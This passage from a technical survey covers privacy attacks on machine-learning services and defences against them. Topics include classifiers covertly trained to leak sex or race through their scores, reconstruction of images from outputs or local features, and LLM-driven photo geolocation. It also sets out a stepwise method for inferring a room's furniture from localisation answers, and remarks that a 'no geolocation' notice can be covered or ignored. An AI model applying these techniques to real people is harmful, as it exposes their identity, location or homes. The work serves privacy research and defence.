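Malekzadeh and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two independent attributes and recovered both perfectly. When they mixed the two classifiers' probabilities without first rounding them to 0 or 1, the ranges overlapped slightly, and accuracy was 99% for the stated attribute and 95% for the hidden one. A single linear classifier's two accuracies on the same data always added up to 150%, so it could predict one attribute perfectly only if its accuracy on the other was 50%, no better than chance. A model needs spare capacity to hide an attribute, and neural networks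 have plenty of it.

Anyone who inspected this model would find two classifiers joined together, so Malekzadeh and colleagues also used two methods to train single networks of a standard design.

The first method hides the attribute in the detector's confidence. During training, an extra term pushes the score towards 0 or 1 for one group and towards the middle for the other, while the usual training objective keeps it on the correct side of 0.5. A smiling woman might get 0.95 and a smiling man 0.75. Both count as smiles, but the predictions have entropies of 0.29 and 0.81 bits, so the supplier can tell the groups apart by checking whether the entropy is above a threshold.

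The second method trains the detector together with a small decoder, a network that predicts the hidden attribute from the scores. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors, and the supplier keeps the decoder. With a weight of 0.7 on smiles and 0.3 on sex, the detector was 92.36% accurate on smiles, and the decoder predicted sex from its scores with 97.21% accuracy. A separate classifier trained only to recognise sex reached 97.67%.

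The table gives the accuracy with which the supplier could read four hidden attributes from a smile detector's output.

| Hidden attribute | Ordinary detector | Curious, raw scores | Curious, normalised scores | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | 79.6% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| Sex | 68.2% | 97.2% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0% | 88.6% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |

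Accuracy on smiles stayed between 91.6% and 92.4% throughout, so a customer comparing products by accuracy would not notice a difference. How accurately the curious detector reveals an attribute depends more on how easily a network can recognise that attribute than on its connection with smiling. The detector revealed sex more accurately than whether the mouth was open, even though sex has much less to do with smiling.

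The hidden attribute can have more values than the output has classes. On another collection of faces, a detector that sorted people into two age groups revealed which of five racial categories they belonged to with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for an ordinary detector. Both detectors were 83% accurate on age.

### Raw and normalised scores

A classifier first computes raw scores, also called logits, which can be any numbers. Most services convert them to normalised scores with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

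$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every raw score does not change the normalised scores. For example, the raw scores (2, 0) and (7, 5) both become about (0.88, 0.12). A supplier who receives raw scores could use the first pair for a smiling woman and the second for a smiling man, and anyone who looked at the normalised scores would see the same 0.88 in both cases. Normalising prevents this by removing the constant, which leaves a two-class detector with one free number instead of two.

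The confidence method worked well on normalised scores, as the table shows. The decoder method did less well on them. With equal weights, it revealed sex with 92.7% accuracy but lowered accuracy on smiles to 90.2%, and with more weight on sex, accuracy on smiles fell to 67.7%. The difference between raw and normalised scores shrinks as the number of classes grows. For a classifier with two age groups, the decoder method revealed whether a person was white with 86.8% accuracy from raw scores and 69.9% from normalised ones. With five age groups, the figures were 86.6% and 79.4%.

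### Why encryption and on-device processing do not stop it

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the probability of fraud from a video of a customer describing a claim. To protect the customer's privacy, the insurer could run the whole model on the customer's phone and receive only that probability, or compute it under encryption so that nobody else sees the video or the features. Both methods reveal only the agreed output. But if that output is 0.2 where a model trained only to estimate fraud would have given 0, the output the customer agreed to share also contains the hidden attribute.

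Giving users a copy of the model doesn't solve this. Malekzadeh and colleagues let the user see every parameter and intermediate value. The user can then see how the network computes its score, but not why training produced that score for a particular face.

The attack works only if the supplier receives the scores. If the service computes on encrypted data and only the user can decrypt the result, the supplier learns nothing from the attack unless the user later shares the result.

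### Rebuilding an input from its scores

The inverse networks that turn features into pictures also work on output scores. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, attacked a classifier that output a score for each of the 530 people it could recognise. They trained the inverse network only on photographs of other celebrities. Because many services return only the highest scores, they set the rest to zero during training. Their network produced recognisable faces from just the top ten scores, whereas one trained on complete lists produced meaningless images from shortened ones.

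An attack can reconstruct a recognisable face without reproducing the photograph the user submitted. In one test, the user's photograph showed a face from the side. The attack produced the same person facing forwards when the attacker had the top 10 or 50 scores, and showed the face from the side only when the attacker had 100. With few scores, the inverse network mostly produced a typical picture of the person the scores indicated.

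Yang and colleagues treat recovering a typical picture of a class as a separate attack. It exposes the people in the training data, and an attacker needs only access to the model and can act before users submit any data. *Network Inversion for Extreme-Case Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, for example, describes a method that recovers images resembling the training data from a classifier's parameters. A reconstruction shows that scores reveal a user's input only if it matches details that differ between pictures of the same class, such as pose, lighting or background.

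*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) provides evidence of this kind for ordinary ImageNet classifiers that were not designed to leak. Reconstructions from the raw scores looked good even for pictures that the classifier had labelled wrongly. The wrong label could not have produced them, so the other scores must have carried information about the picture. The reconstructions were still far from perfect, as the classifier gave them the same label as a correctly labelled original only about half of the time.

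This limits how far the reassuring result for the ordinary smile detector applies. Malekzadeh and colleagues tested classifiers with two to five classes, while ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000. Even with so few classes, an ordinary age classifier's raw scores revealed whether a person was white with 62.4% accuracy for two age groups and 67.0% for five, compared with 58% for always guessing the more common answer.

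An attacker also cannot confirm a reconstructed picture by running it through the model, as they can with a recovered prompt. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, generated images that look like random noise but get near-perfect scores for a chosen class, so matching the scores is weak evidence of having found the input. The attacker has to rely on knowledge of what real pictures look like, which brings back the problem of invented detail.

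A dishonest supplier can do much better by training the classifier and the inverse network together, so that the scores carry the information the inverse network uses to rebuild the picture. Yang and colleagues introduced this approach, and Malekzadeh and Gündüz studied it more thoroughly in *Vicious Classifiers* (2022). Unlike with the curious smile detector, the supplier doesn't have to choose a sensitive attribute in advance, because it can look for any attribute in the rebuilt picture.

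The table shows results from raw scores, with reconstruction weighted three times as heavily as classification. All the pictures were 32 by 32 pixels.

| Pictures | Number of scores | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, dishonest | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 22.4 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 15.6 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 68.1% | 64.6% | 18.5 | 0.65 |
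| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 200 | 47.0% | 42.7% | 19.0 | 0.69 |
| CelebA faces | 40 | 88.4% | 86.4% | 19.6 | 0.84 |

An attacker can reconstruct a handwritten digit from ten scores, but not a varied colour photograph. For the faces, each score is for a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether the person wears glasses, and 40 scores gave a close likeness. With equal weights on the two tasks, the SSIM for faces rose from 0.51 with one score to 0.68 with ten and 0.81 with 40. The 0.51 probably reflects how alike cropped portraits are. Malekzadeh and Gündüz also divide each picture's distance from the average picture by its distance from the reconstruction, using a distance that accounts for correlations between pixels. A ratio of 1 means the attack did no better than guessing the average. For faces, the mean ratio was 1.003 with one score, 1.08 with ten and 1.24 with 40, so a single score was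 almost no improvement on that guess.

Normalising the scores made the attack harder for ordinary classes. On Tiny ImageNet, the SSIM was 0.57 and accuracy was 42.4%, even with reconstruction weighted five times as heavily as classification. Normalising does not protect yes-or-no attributes that each have a separate score, because the usual function for these, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, has an exact inverse. The supplier can therefore recover the raw score from every probability.

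### How many bits an answer can carry

A classifier that answers with one of $N$ labels can reveal at most $\log_2 N$ bits per answer, however its supplier trained it. For 1,000 labels the limit is 9.97 bits, and it is lower if some labels are more common than others. Conveying the correct label uses some of these bits, leaving fewer for other information.

A full list of scores has much more room. Malekzadeh and Gündüz count the possible lists when a service rounds normalised scores to $q$ decimal places and the rounded scores still add up to 1:

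$$\binom{10^q + N - 1}{N - 1}.$$

The logarithm of this number is the most that the list can carry. For 1,000 classes, the limits are as follows.

| Output | Most it can carry per query |
|---|---|
| Label only | 10 bits |
| Scores rounded to one decimal place | 78 bits |
| Scores rounded to two decimal places | 479 bits |
| Raw scores, 32 bits each | 32,000 bits |

A 32-by-32 colour picture takes 24,576 bits without compression, so a full list of raw scores could encode all of it. That capacity is an upper limit, and a real classifier's scores will carry far less information about the picture. A language model's next-token probabilities form a much longer list, so their upper limit is correspondingly higher.

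Even a coarse score is worrying for attribute inference, because a person's sex takes only one bit to encode. A two-class smile detector whose score has one decimal place can give 11 different answers, or about 3.5 bits, which is more than enough to encode both whether the person is smiling and their sex.

The limit also applies to each query separately, so a thousand answers about the same picture could carry up to 10,000 bits, even if each is only a label. Moran and Juvekar (2019), in *Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures*, recovered a significant amount of information about a hidden input from very limited outputs by making different small changes to the input and observing how the outputs changed. The attacker must be able to alter the hidden input and run it again, which a server that receives only one answer cannot do.

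### Restricting the output

Releasing only the label is the strictest way to limit what the scores reveal. Malekzadeh and Gündüz rate this as perfect privacy because the service learns only the result of the stated task. However, the service can no longer list several likely answers, judge how sure the model is, or notice an input unlike anything in the training data.

"Perfect" is too strong for two reasons. First, the label itself can reveal something about the hidden attribute. In the CelebA training pictures, knowing only whether a person was smiling was enough to guess correctly 77.5% of the time whether their mouth was open, so most of what the ordinary detector's scores revealed about open mouths was already in the label. Second, a dishonest supplier could make the choice of label depend on the hidden attribute. None of the top labels for the dashboard photograph was quite right, so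 a classifier that answered "sports car" for one group of users and "cab" for another would lose no accuracy on such a picture. Neither set of experiments tested this, and a two-class detector that is nearly always right could reveal little this way without losing accuracy.

Rounding the scores helps against secrets hidden in the later decimal places, but a supplier who expects rounding can hide the secret in the first decimal place. For example, rounding to one decimal place does not change the scores 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Returning only the highest few scores has a similar weakness, because Yang and colleagues trained their attack on shortened lists of scores.

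Random noise has to be large to hide the attribute. Suppose the device adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the four-value score. The smile answer is still almost always right, because 0.2 and 0.8 are each three standard deviations from the threshold of 0.5. The values for men and women are two standard deviations apart, so the supplier can still tell them apart about 84% of the time. If the user submits the same photograph four times with fresh noise each time, averaging the scores raises this to about 98%. Reusing the same noise for repeated submissions would prevent the averaging, but the supplier could still combine answers from different photographs of the same person.

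Keeping the answer from the service avoids these calculations. In *Confidential Inference via Ternary Model Partitioning* (2018), the protected hardware encrypts the final answer and sends it only to the user. This suits an app that names plants, where the service doesn't need the answer, but not age checks, identity checks or insurance claims, where the service must act on the result. In those cases, the device could apply the label-only remedy and send a yes or no instead of a score. Users may also reveal the scores themselves. Yang and colleagues mention people who post scores from face-beauty apps on social media, where anyone can feed them to an inverse network.

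### Auditing the model

An honest company can check its own outputs before it launches a service. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes an encoder that made features much harder to reconstruct, but on some datasets the final predictions still revealed a sensitive attribute. The paper recommends comparing how well someone could predict each sensitive attribute with the outputs and without them. Without that comparison, the ordinary smile detector's 68.2% for sex would look like a serious leak. If the test finds a real leak, the company can return less detailed results, combine the results of many users, or restrict which staff can see them.

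Checking a supplier who may be dishonest is harder. An auditor can give the model faces labelled with sex, train a decoder on the scores and see whether it beats guessing. But the auditor has to choose which attributes to test and needs data labelled with all of them, and the supplier often holds that data. The attribute could also be one that nobody would think to test. Malekzadeh and colleagues point to work showing that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays, which clinical experts can barely do.

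Tests that don't require naming the attribute look for side effects of the hidden task, such as higher entropy, since scores that carry an extra fact tend to be more varied. An ordinary classifier with three age groups had an average output entropy of 0.48 bits, and a curious one that also encoded race had 0.63. But when Malekzadeh and colleagues added a penalty for entropy during training, the curious classifier's average fell to 0.36, below that of the ordinary one. It still revealed race with 82% accuracy, down from 83%, and was no less accurate on age. An auditor who flagged the model with higher entropy would therefore have rejected the ordinary classifier. The penalty was less effective with normalised scores, where lowering the entropy removed more of the hidden information.

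Malekzadeh and Gündüz propose training the suspect model a little further on a small public dataset for its stated task. A model trained only for that task should already be close to the best solution and change little, while one also trained for a second purpose should change more. The test works without knowing what the second purpose is. However, it needs several rounds of training and a threshold for how much change is suspicious, and a model trained badly for its stated task alone might also change a lot.

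Altering the model before use is not a reliable substitute for detecting the problem. Malekzadeh and colleagues removed the smallest parameters to try to destroy the hidden task while preserving the stated one. With the entropy penalty, the hidden attribute stayed readable until they had removed about half of the parameters, after which accuracy on both tasks fell sharply. They also trained a new smile detector, half the size, to imitate a curious one on unlabeled pictures. The new detector revealed sex with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the original, so a company that builds its own model from a supplier's scores can inherit the leak without knowing it.

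## Experiments on location: photographs, visual features and camera positions

An observer can also infer where someone took a photograph. The dashboard photograph showed its location on a map, but most pictures contain no map, and locating them used to take an expert hours. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *GeoCloak* that general-purpose AI models can now do it in minutes.

A service that tells a headset or robot where it is inside a building has to work out the device's position, so the private information is mainly the room's appearance and contents.

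### Locating ordinary photographs

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 outdoor photographs from around the world for *Not Where You Think*. They removed the metadata and excluded pictures with famous landmarks or anything that directly gave the location. Their attack, GeoTrace, prompts a commercial model in two stages. The model first lists clues, such as signs, road markings, plants and building styles, without guessing the place. It then searches the web and narrows the location from country to state, city, neighbourhood and street, stopping early if the evidence runs out.

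One picture showed a shopping street with signs for Sephora, Blue Nile and Pinstripes. All three are chains, but the model found a district in Austin, Texas, that has a branch of each.

With Gemini-3-Flash, a fairly cheap Google model, GeoTrace located 25.7% of the photographs to within 1 km and 58.5% to within 25 km, at about 17 cents per photograph. The median error was 9 km, but the mean was 521 km because a few guesses were very far off. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the rates were 17.0% and 48.4%. Asking GPT-5-mini directly for the location gave 7.6% and 39.2%, so the two-stage method helped most with precise locations.

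Shi and colleagues also examined which clues the model mentioned in its reasoning. It mentioned signs for 69% of the photographs it located to within 1 km, and small street fixtures for 66%. For coarser locations, it relied more on vegetation and climate. A model's written reasoning may not match what determined its answer, but tests of edited photographs also suggest that small clues are important.

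Other experiments used different pictures and measures, so their rates are not directly comparable:

- Jin, Li and Sun (2026), in *VEILLENS*, used 500 dashcam pictures from 18 European cities. Gemini-3.1-Pro located 40.2% to within 0.5 km and 74.4% to within 10 km. GPT-5.2 managed 11.4% and 39.8%.
- Wu and colleagues started with 1,779 photographs from 108 countries and excluded those dominated by a world-famous landmark. Across 11 combinations of model and method, attackers named the right city for 41.2% of the rest on average. The best combination reached 51.3%.
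- Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEO-Detective*, gave OpenAI's o3 model extra tools, including reverse image search, and tested it on 1,000 Flickr photographs. It named the right city for 63.2% of the easy pictures and 11.7% of the difficult ones, compared with 58.0% and 9.7% for o3 without the tools.

Some of these rates may be too high because the pictures could have been in the models' training data. Shi and colleagues took 479 of their 525 photographs from existing research collections. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their Flickr pictures, so they also tested the models on a collection from April 2025 that was unlikely to be in the training data. City-level accuracy on that collection was typically below 24%, although most of its pictures were easy or moderate by their scoring. They attribute errors on this collection to conflicting clues, such as British-style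 decorations on an American house, but memorised Flickr pictures could also explain part of the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

### Editing the photograph first

Deleting metadata does not stop these attacks, because they work from the picture itself. Blurring text in the pictures did little to stop them in Jin and colleagues' tests, lowering the share of pictures located to within 0.5 km from 40.2% to 37.6%.

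Zhang and colleagues added a visible notice that geolocating the image was prohibited. The share of pictures for which o3 gave no location rose from 33% to 94%, and from 21% to 84% with the extra tools. The notice works only if the model follows it. An attacker could cover up the notice or use a model less likely to follow it.

Shi and colleagues' defence, GeoShift, replaces the clues with false ones. It chooses a false location with a climate, terrain and density of buildings similar to the real one's, then edits a few details to match that location. In a photograph of a tall ship in San Diego, it changed the ship's name from "Surprise" to "Endeavour", replaced the word "Berkeley" with "Sydney" and turned the American flag into an Australian one. GPT-5-mini located 44.0% of the pictures to within 25 km when the clues were removed but not replaced, compared with 9.1% after GeoShift.

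GeoCloak, by Wu and colleagues, edits a photo's small but revealing objects first and continues until its own model can no longer identify the country. It can also add faint noise designed to mislead image models. VeilLens, by Jin and colleagues, lets the user approve each edit and choose how precise a location the photo may reveal.

| Defence | Attacker | What counts as success | Before | After |
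|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoShift | Gemini-3-Flash | Within 1 km | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| GeoShift | Gemini-3-Flash | Within 25 km | 58.5% | 12.0% |
| GeoCloak | Average of 11 set-ups | Right city | 41.2% | 9.9% |
| VeilLens | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Within 0.5 km | 40.2% | 14.6% |
| VeilLens | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Within 10 km | 74.4% | 36.4% |

VeilLens's more elaborate process added little protection here. Gemini-3.1-Pro located 14.6% of the pictures to within 0.5 km after VeilLens processed them, compared with 17.4% when Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-Image-2, an image editor, to hide the location.

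Adaptive attacks recovered some of the lost accuracy. When Shi and colleagues let Gemini-3-Flash make three guesses, at least one was within 25 km for 23.6% of the edited pictures, although three guesses are an easier test than one. Wu and colleagues told five models to discard clues that looked manipulated, which raised their average success on edited pictures from 11.1% to 15.9%. Several photographs of the same place would help an attacker more. If the defence makes one appear to be from Sydney and another from Cape Town, the attacker can tell that something is wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing one false location for the whole set, but did not test this.

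These defences also need the original photograph, and GeoShift and GeoCloak need its true location too. A user who runs them through a commercial model therefore gives the model's provider the information they want to hide from others. Wu and colleagues also tested GeoCloak with open models that a user could run privately. On one collection, this version reduced city-level accuracy from 24.1% to 7.4%, while the commercial version reduced it to 4.0%. Users can therefore get most of the protection without an outside provider.

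### Locating a photograph from its features

All four studies gave the attacker the photograph itself, either original or edited. None measured how well someone could locate a photograph from the features sent in split inference.

An attacker could reconstruct the picture and give it to a geolocation model. This would probably work for early layers, where reconstructions are close to the original. For deeper layers, the generator might produce false versions of the small signs that precise locations depend on, which would mislead the model just as GeoShift's edits do. Vegetation and terrain seem more likely to survive, so the attacker might still identify the region. Alternatively, the attacker could train a classifier to predict location directly from the features, as Song and Shmatikov did for the type of scene.

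### Turning a map back into pictures

Visual localisation means working out a camera's position and direction from a picture. *Privacy-Preserving Representations are not Enough* (Chelani, Sattler and colleagues, 2023) names Google's Visual Positioning System, Microsoft's Azure Spatial Anchors and Niantic's Lightship as examples of cloud services that do this.

Many such systems use local features. A local feature consists of the position of a distinctive point in the picture, such as the corner of a table, and a descriptor, a list of numbers that describes the small area around the point. The server stores a 3D map made from earlier pictures of the same place, in which each point has a position in space and one or more descriptors. It matches the new picture's descriptors with those in the map, then calculates where the camera must have been for the matched points to appear where they did.

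Sending local features instead of the picture does not hide what the picture shows. Panek, Beliansky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* that even a sparse set of feature positions and descriptors is enough to recover a detailed image. A network trained on pairs of pictures and local features can fill in the areas between the points.

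The same attack works on the stored map. The attacker chooses an imaginary camera position and calculates where each 3D point would appear from there. The network then turns these 2D positions and their descriptors into a picture. An intruder who steals the map can therefore see the room even from viewpoints where no photograph was taken. *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* (Pittaluga et al., 2019) introduced this attack.

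### Hiding points in lines

In *Privacy Preserving Image-Based Localization*, Speciale, Schönberger and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this by hiding where the points are. They were concerned about devices such as Microsoft's HoloLens headset and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which map their surroundings in the background without most users thinking about it.

Their method replaces each point $X$ in the map with a line that passes through it in a random direction $v$. The server stores the descriptor, the direction and the cross product $w = X \times v$, and deletes $X$. Moving the point any distance $t$ along the line leaves the stored numbers unchanged:

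$$(X + tv) \times v = X \times v + t\,(v \times v) = X \times v.$$

A single line therefore contains no information about where the point was on it. The result is called a line cloud, and it looks like a meaningless tangle to a person.

The server can still locate a camera using lines in place of known points, but it needs more matches. A camera's position and direction have six unknowns. A match with a known point gives two equations, one for the point's horizontal position in the image and one for its vertical position, so three matches are enough. A match with a line gives only one equation, because the point could appear anywhere along the line's image, so the server needs at least six matches.

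The weakness is that most points in a room lie on surfaces such as walls and tables, close to other points. The lines through two neighbouring points usually pass close to each other near those points and are farther apart elsewhere. An attacker can follow one line, find where other lines pass close to it and guess that the hidden point is there. Speciale and colleagues give each line a random direction, which protects each point separately but does not hide this pattern.

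Later schemes tried to disguise the pattern. One draws each line through a random pair of points, and a refined version avoids pairs on the same flat surface. *Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information* (2024) describes a more general attack that works if the attacker can tell which hidden points were neighbours. According to Panek and colleagues, the attack recovers the positions for essentially all existing schemes that hide them geometrically, and the attacker can identify neighbours from the descriptors, which these schemes leave in place.

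The attack recovers positions less accurately when more of the supposed neighbours are wrong, which is why ray clouds, a recent type of line cloud, resisted it best. The outline of the scene was still recognisable in the rebuilt images. Once an attacker has approximate positions, the original inversion attack works again and can reveal faces, documents and the pictures on a wall.

Other researchers change the descriptors instead, making them too vague to rebuild fine detail from but still specific enough to match. Panek and colleagues know of no attack that defeats LDP-FEAT, the most recent of these methods. Vaguer descriptors produce fewer correct matches or more false ones, which makes localisation slower and less accurate.

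### Replacing pictures with outlines

In April 2026, Panek and colleagues tested the simpler approach of altering the pictures before any other processing. Their system has no permanent 3D map. The server stores altered reference pictures with known camera positions, the user sends a picture altered in the same way, and ordinary matching software compares them.

They tried masking only sensitive objects, such as people, vehicles, screens and signs. They also tried replacing the whole picture with the outlines of its segments, the regions an image model divides it into. The table shows how often the system found the camera's position to within 25 cm and its orientation to within 2 degrees in pictures of the old centre of Aachen, Germany.

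| Pictures | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| Sensitive objects blacked out | 85.2% | 67.0% |
| Outlines of fine segments | 74.0% | 60.2% |
| Segments coloured by type of object | 44.7% | 16.2% |
| Heavy blur | 30.0% | 10.5% |

Masking barely reduced accuracy, partly because people and cars move around and are of little use for localisation. Outlines reduced it moderately, but indoors they located 79.6% of pictures to within 5 cm and 5 degrees, while the best earlier private method in the comparison located 46.9%. Outlines worked better when the reference pictures were also converted to outlines. In one daytime test, this located 71.7% of pictures, compared with 54.6% when the reference pictures were left unaltered.

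These results measure accuracy. Panek and colleagues did not measure privacy, arguing that no single measure suits every user. They argue that outlines protect privacy because many different pictures have the same outlines, so an attacker cannot recover colours or textures. By their definition, a method preserves privacy if it hides details such as which painting hangs on the wall, even if it reveals the room's layout and the types of object in it. That may suit someone who wants to hide documents, but not someone who wants to hide that they own a safe.

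Fine outlines can also include the letters of large text. Panek and colleagues reduced this by finding text and leaving it out of the segmentation, which lowered daytime accuracy only from 71.7% to 70.1%. An intruder who steals many outline pictures of the same room could combine them to work out its 3D structure or see enough of an unusual object to identify it.

A bigger gap is that the main tests also used information from the original pictures. The system chose which reference pictures to compare using a list of 2,048 numbers computed from each original picture. Panek and colleagues assume this list protects privacy because it summarises the whole image and seems unlikely to preserve details. But Song and Shmatikov could often identify people from only 64 numbers, so this assumption needs testing. A safer design would compute the list from the altered picture, which Panek and colleagues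 also tried.

### Finding furniture from camera positions

Chelani and colleagues showed that the camera positions a service returns can reveal what is in a room, even if the map and the users' pictures are perfectly hidden and the service returns nothing else. The attacker is an ordinary user of the service, and the person who loses privacy is the one whose room is in the map.

The attack works because a localisation service has to accept approximate matches to keep working when objects move or the lighting changes. If someone submits a picture of an office chair, the service may match it to a similar chair in the room and return the position from which a camera would see that chair the same way.

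1. The attacker finds a video of a chair, or films one in a shop, and takes many still pictures from it.
2. From these they build a 3D model of the chair, which also tells them where the camera was relative to the chair in each picture. They set the model's scale from the usual size of such a chair.
3. They submit the pictures to the service, which returns a camera position and direction in the room for each one it can match.
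4. Each answer implies a place for the chair. Say the attacker took the first picture 2 metres in front of the chair, and the service puts the camera at (5, 1), looking north. The chair must then be at (5, 3), facing south.
5. The attacker checks which answers agree. A picture from 2 metres to the chair's left comes back as (7, 3), looking west, which also puts the chair at (5, 3), facing south. A picture from 2 metres behind comes back as (1, 6), looking south, which puts it at (1, 4). Two of the three answers agree, so the attacker discards the third and averages the other two.
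6. To decide whether the room contains such a chair at all, they compare the share of answers that agree, here two-thirds, with typical shares from rooms known to have one and rooms known not to. If there is no similar chair, the service may still return positions, but they tend to be scattered.
7. They repeat this for desks, beds, ovens and so on, gradually building a rough copy of the room.

Chelani and colleagues tested the attack on seven furnished display rooms in an IKEA shop. They photographed 38 objects separately in another part of the shop, taking 100 to 200 pictures of each. The objects were the same models as those in the rooms, but many differed in colour or size. The researchers ran the server themselves using HLoc, a standard research system, so the test does not show how well the attack works on a commercial service.

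For most rooms, about 40% of the objects that the attack reported were there, and it found about 60% of those present. In a typical room with five of the 38 objects, it would find three, miss two, and wrongly report about four of the other 33, so more than half of its list would be wrong. Random guesses would be right 19% of the time. In the best room, with the most robust matching method, 75% of the reported objects were there, and the attack found 85% of those present. With an older and less robust method, it found none of the objects in one room under two of the three settings.

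The attack seemed better at placing objects that the attacker already knew were there. It placed many of them close to their true positions, and it also worked in an office where the attacker's chair, desk and bookshelf looked quite different from the real ones. But Chelani and colleagues judged the placements by eye and adjusted the error limits for different objects, so this evidence is weaker than the counts.

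The attacker must also be able to query the map of that particular room, and each picture should show one main object. The tests assumed that the attacker knew the map's scale, although two matching pairs of camera positions would be enough to work it out. Restricting who can query a private map would stop strangers from using the attack, but not a guest or colleague with permission to query it.

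The attacker never needs to see the map, so hiding it in a line cloud does not help. Encrypting the data that users send, as Apple does for its landmark search, would not help either, because the attacker is a user and can read the answers.

Chelani and colleagues considered having the service reject pictures in which nearly all the matches fall on a single object. In tests on three objects in three other rooms, they found it hard to decide how large a share of matches to allow on one object. A picture of a monitor usually includes part of the desk, so it can pass as genuine, while an honest user may photograph just one object. The service would also need a list of the objects in the room, which an intruder could steal.

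## Tests of defences that alter the features

In split inference, the device can alter the features before sending them, so that the server can still compute the answer but an attacker can infer less from them. This takes far less computation than encryption because the server runs its layers almost as usual. Most of these defences use a training objective that combines a task term, which keeps the answer accurate, with a privacy term, which penalises some measure of leakage. Their reported success depends heavily on which attack their designers tested them against.

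### Learned noise

Random noise strong enough to stop an attack usually makes the model inaccurate too. In *NoPeek*, Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020) added enough uniform noise to a face classifier's features to prevent reconstruction, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

*Shredder* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for noise that a trained network can tolerate. It leaves the network's parameters unchanged and trains the noise, which has one number for each feature.

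1. They draw starting noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.
2. They add it to the features of training pictures, run the server's layers and measure the classification error.
3. They adjust the noise to minimise the classification error minus a multiple of the noise's total size. The subtraction rewards larger noise wherever the network can tolerate it.
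4. Once accuracy is acceptable, they fit a Laplace distribution to the noise. They save this distribution and the order of the noise values by size.
5. They repeat this until they have 20 distributions, each with its own order.

For each new input, the device picks one of the 20 at random, draws fresh values from it and arranges them in the saved order.

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested their defence on five image networks and one text network. Accuracy fell by 1.58% on average, and the estimated mutual information between input and features fell by 62 to 94%. A large reduction can still leave much more information than the task requires. For AlexNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the estimate fell from 12,662 bits to 4,439, but specifying the class takes at most 10 bits. The researchers did not try to reconstruct any inputs, so their results don't show what an attacker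 could do with the remaining information.

Arranging the values in a saved order also makes the noise predictable. If someone draws 1,000 values and sorts them, most of the sorted values barely change between draws. More than 99% of the noise's variance then comes from a pattern that repeats whenever the device uses the same order. An attacker who extracted the 20 distributions and orders from a device could subtract each pattern in turn and keep the most plausible result. Mireshghallah and colleagues did not test this, although they assume that the attacker knows the device's layers.

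### Making the features depend less on the input

NoPeek retrains the whole network, using distance correlation as its privacy term. This measure compares the distances between pairs of pictures with the distances between their features. It is high if pictures that differ a lot also have very different features, and zero if pictures and features are independent. In one test, NoPeek lowered the distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22 with a relatively small loss of accuracy.

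Vepakomma and colleagues attacked NoPeek with an inverse network trained on the protected features, and the faces it produced tended towards the average face in the dataset. This is weaker evidence that NoPeek protects privacy than it seems, because an inverse network trained on squared error produces averages whenever it cannot determine the input from the features. The researchers acknowledge that a better attack may exist.

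*Reimagining Mutual Information for Defense against Data Leakage in Collaborative Inference*, by Duan, Sun and colleagues, presents InfoScissors, a defence that trains a small generator to rebuild each picture from its features. The device's layers then learn to make the generator's output no closer to the true picture than to another picture chosen at random. If they succeed, the generator's output no longer reveals which picture the user submitted. Duan and colleagues derive this objective from an upper bound on the mutual information between picture and features.

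Duan and colleagues tested InfoScissors on ResNet-18 with only the first convolutional layer before the split, where attacks are usually easiest. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it reduced the SSIM of reconstructed images to below 0.2 while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. It worked against both an inverse network and a white-box search. However, the inverse network's training set contained only 40 images for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100. They report that the defence also worked against an attacker with more images.

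InfoDecom, by Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, has a simpler privacy term, so it is a good example of how the two parts of the objective interact. For a batch of $N$ pictures, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i}_{\text{task}} \; + \; \lambda\, \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}_{\text{privacy}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the server's layers assign to the correct class of picture $i$, and $z_i$ is that picture's features. For each $i$, the training program picks another picture $j$ at random. The task term falls as $p_i$ rises. The privacy term falls as the features of different pictures move closer together, which should make the pictures harder to tell apart.

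Training minimises the loss, so the weight $\lambda$ determines whether it favours a more accurate network or a more private one. Suppose one network has a task term of 0.5 and a privacy term of 0.10, and another has 0.9 and 0.02. With $\lambda = 1$, their losses are 0.60 and 0.92, so the first network, which is more accurate, has the lower loss. With $\lambda = 10$, the losses are 1.5 and 1.1, so the second, which is more private, has the lower loss.

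Deng and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 and measured the error of an inverse network's reconstructions.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Attacker's MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 0.0822 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| 20 | 72.5% | 0.0854 |
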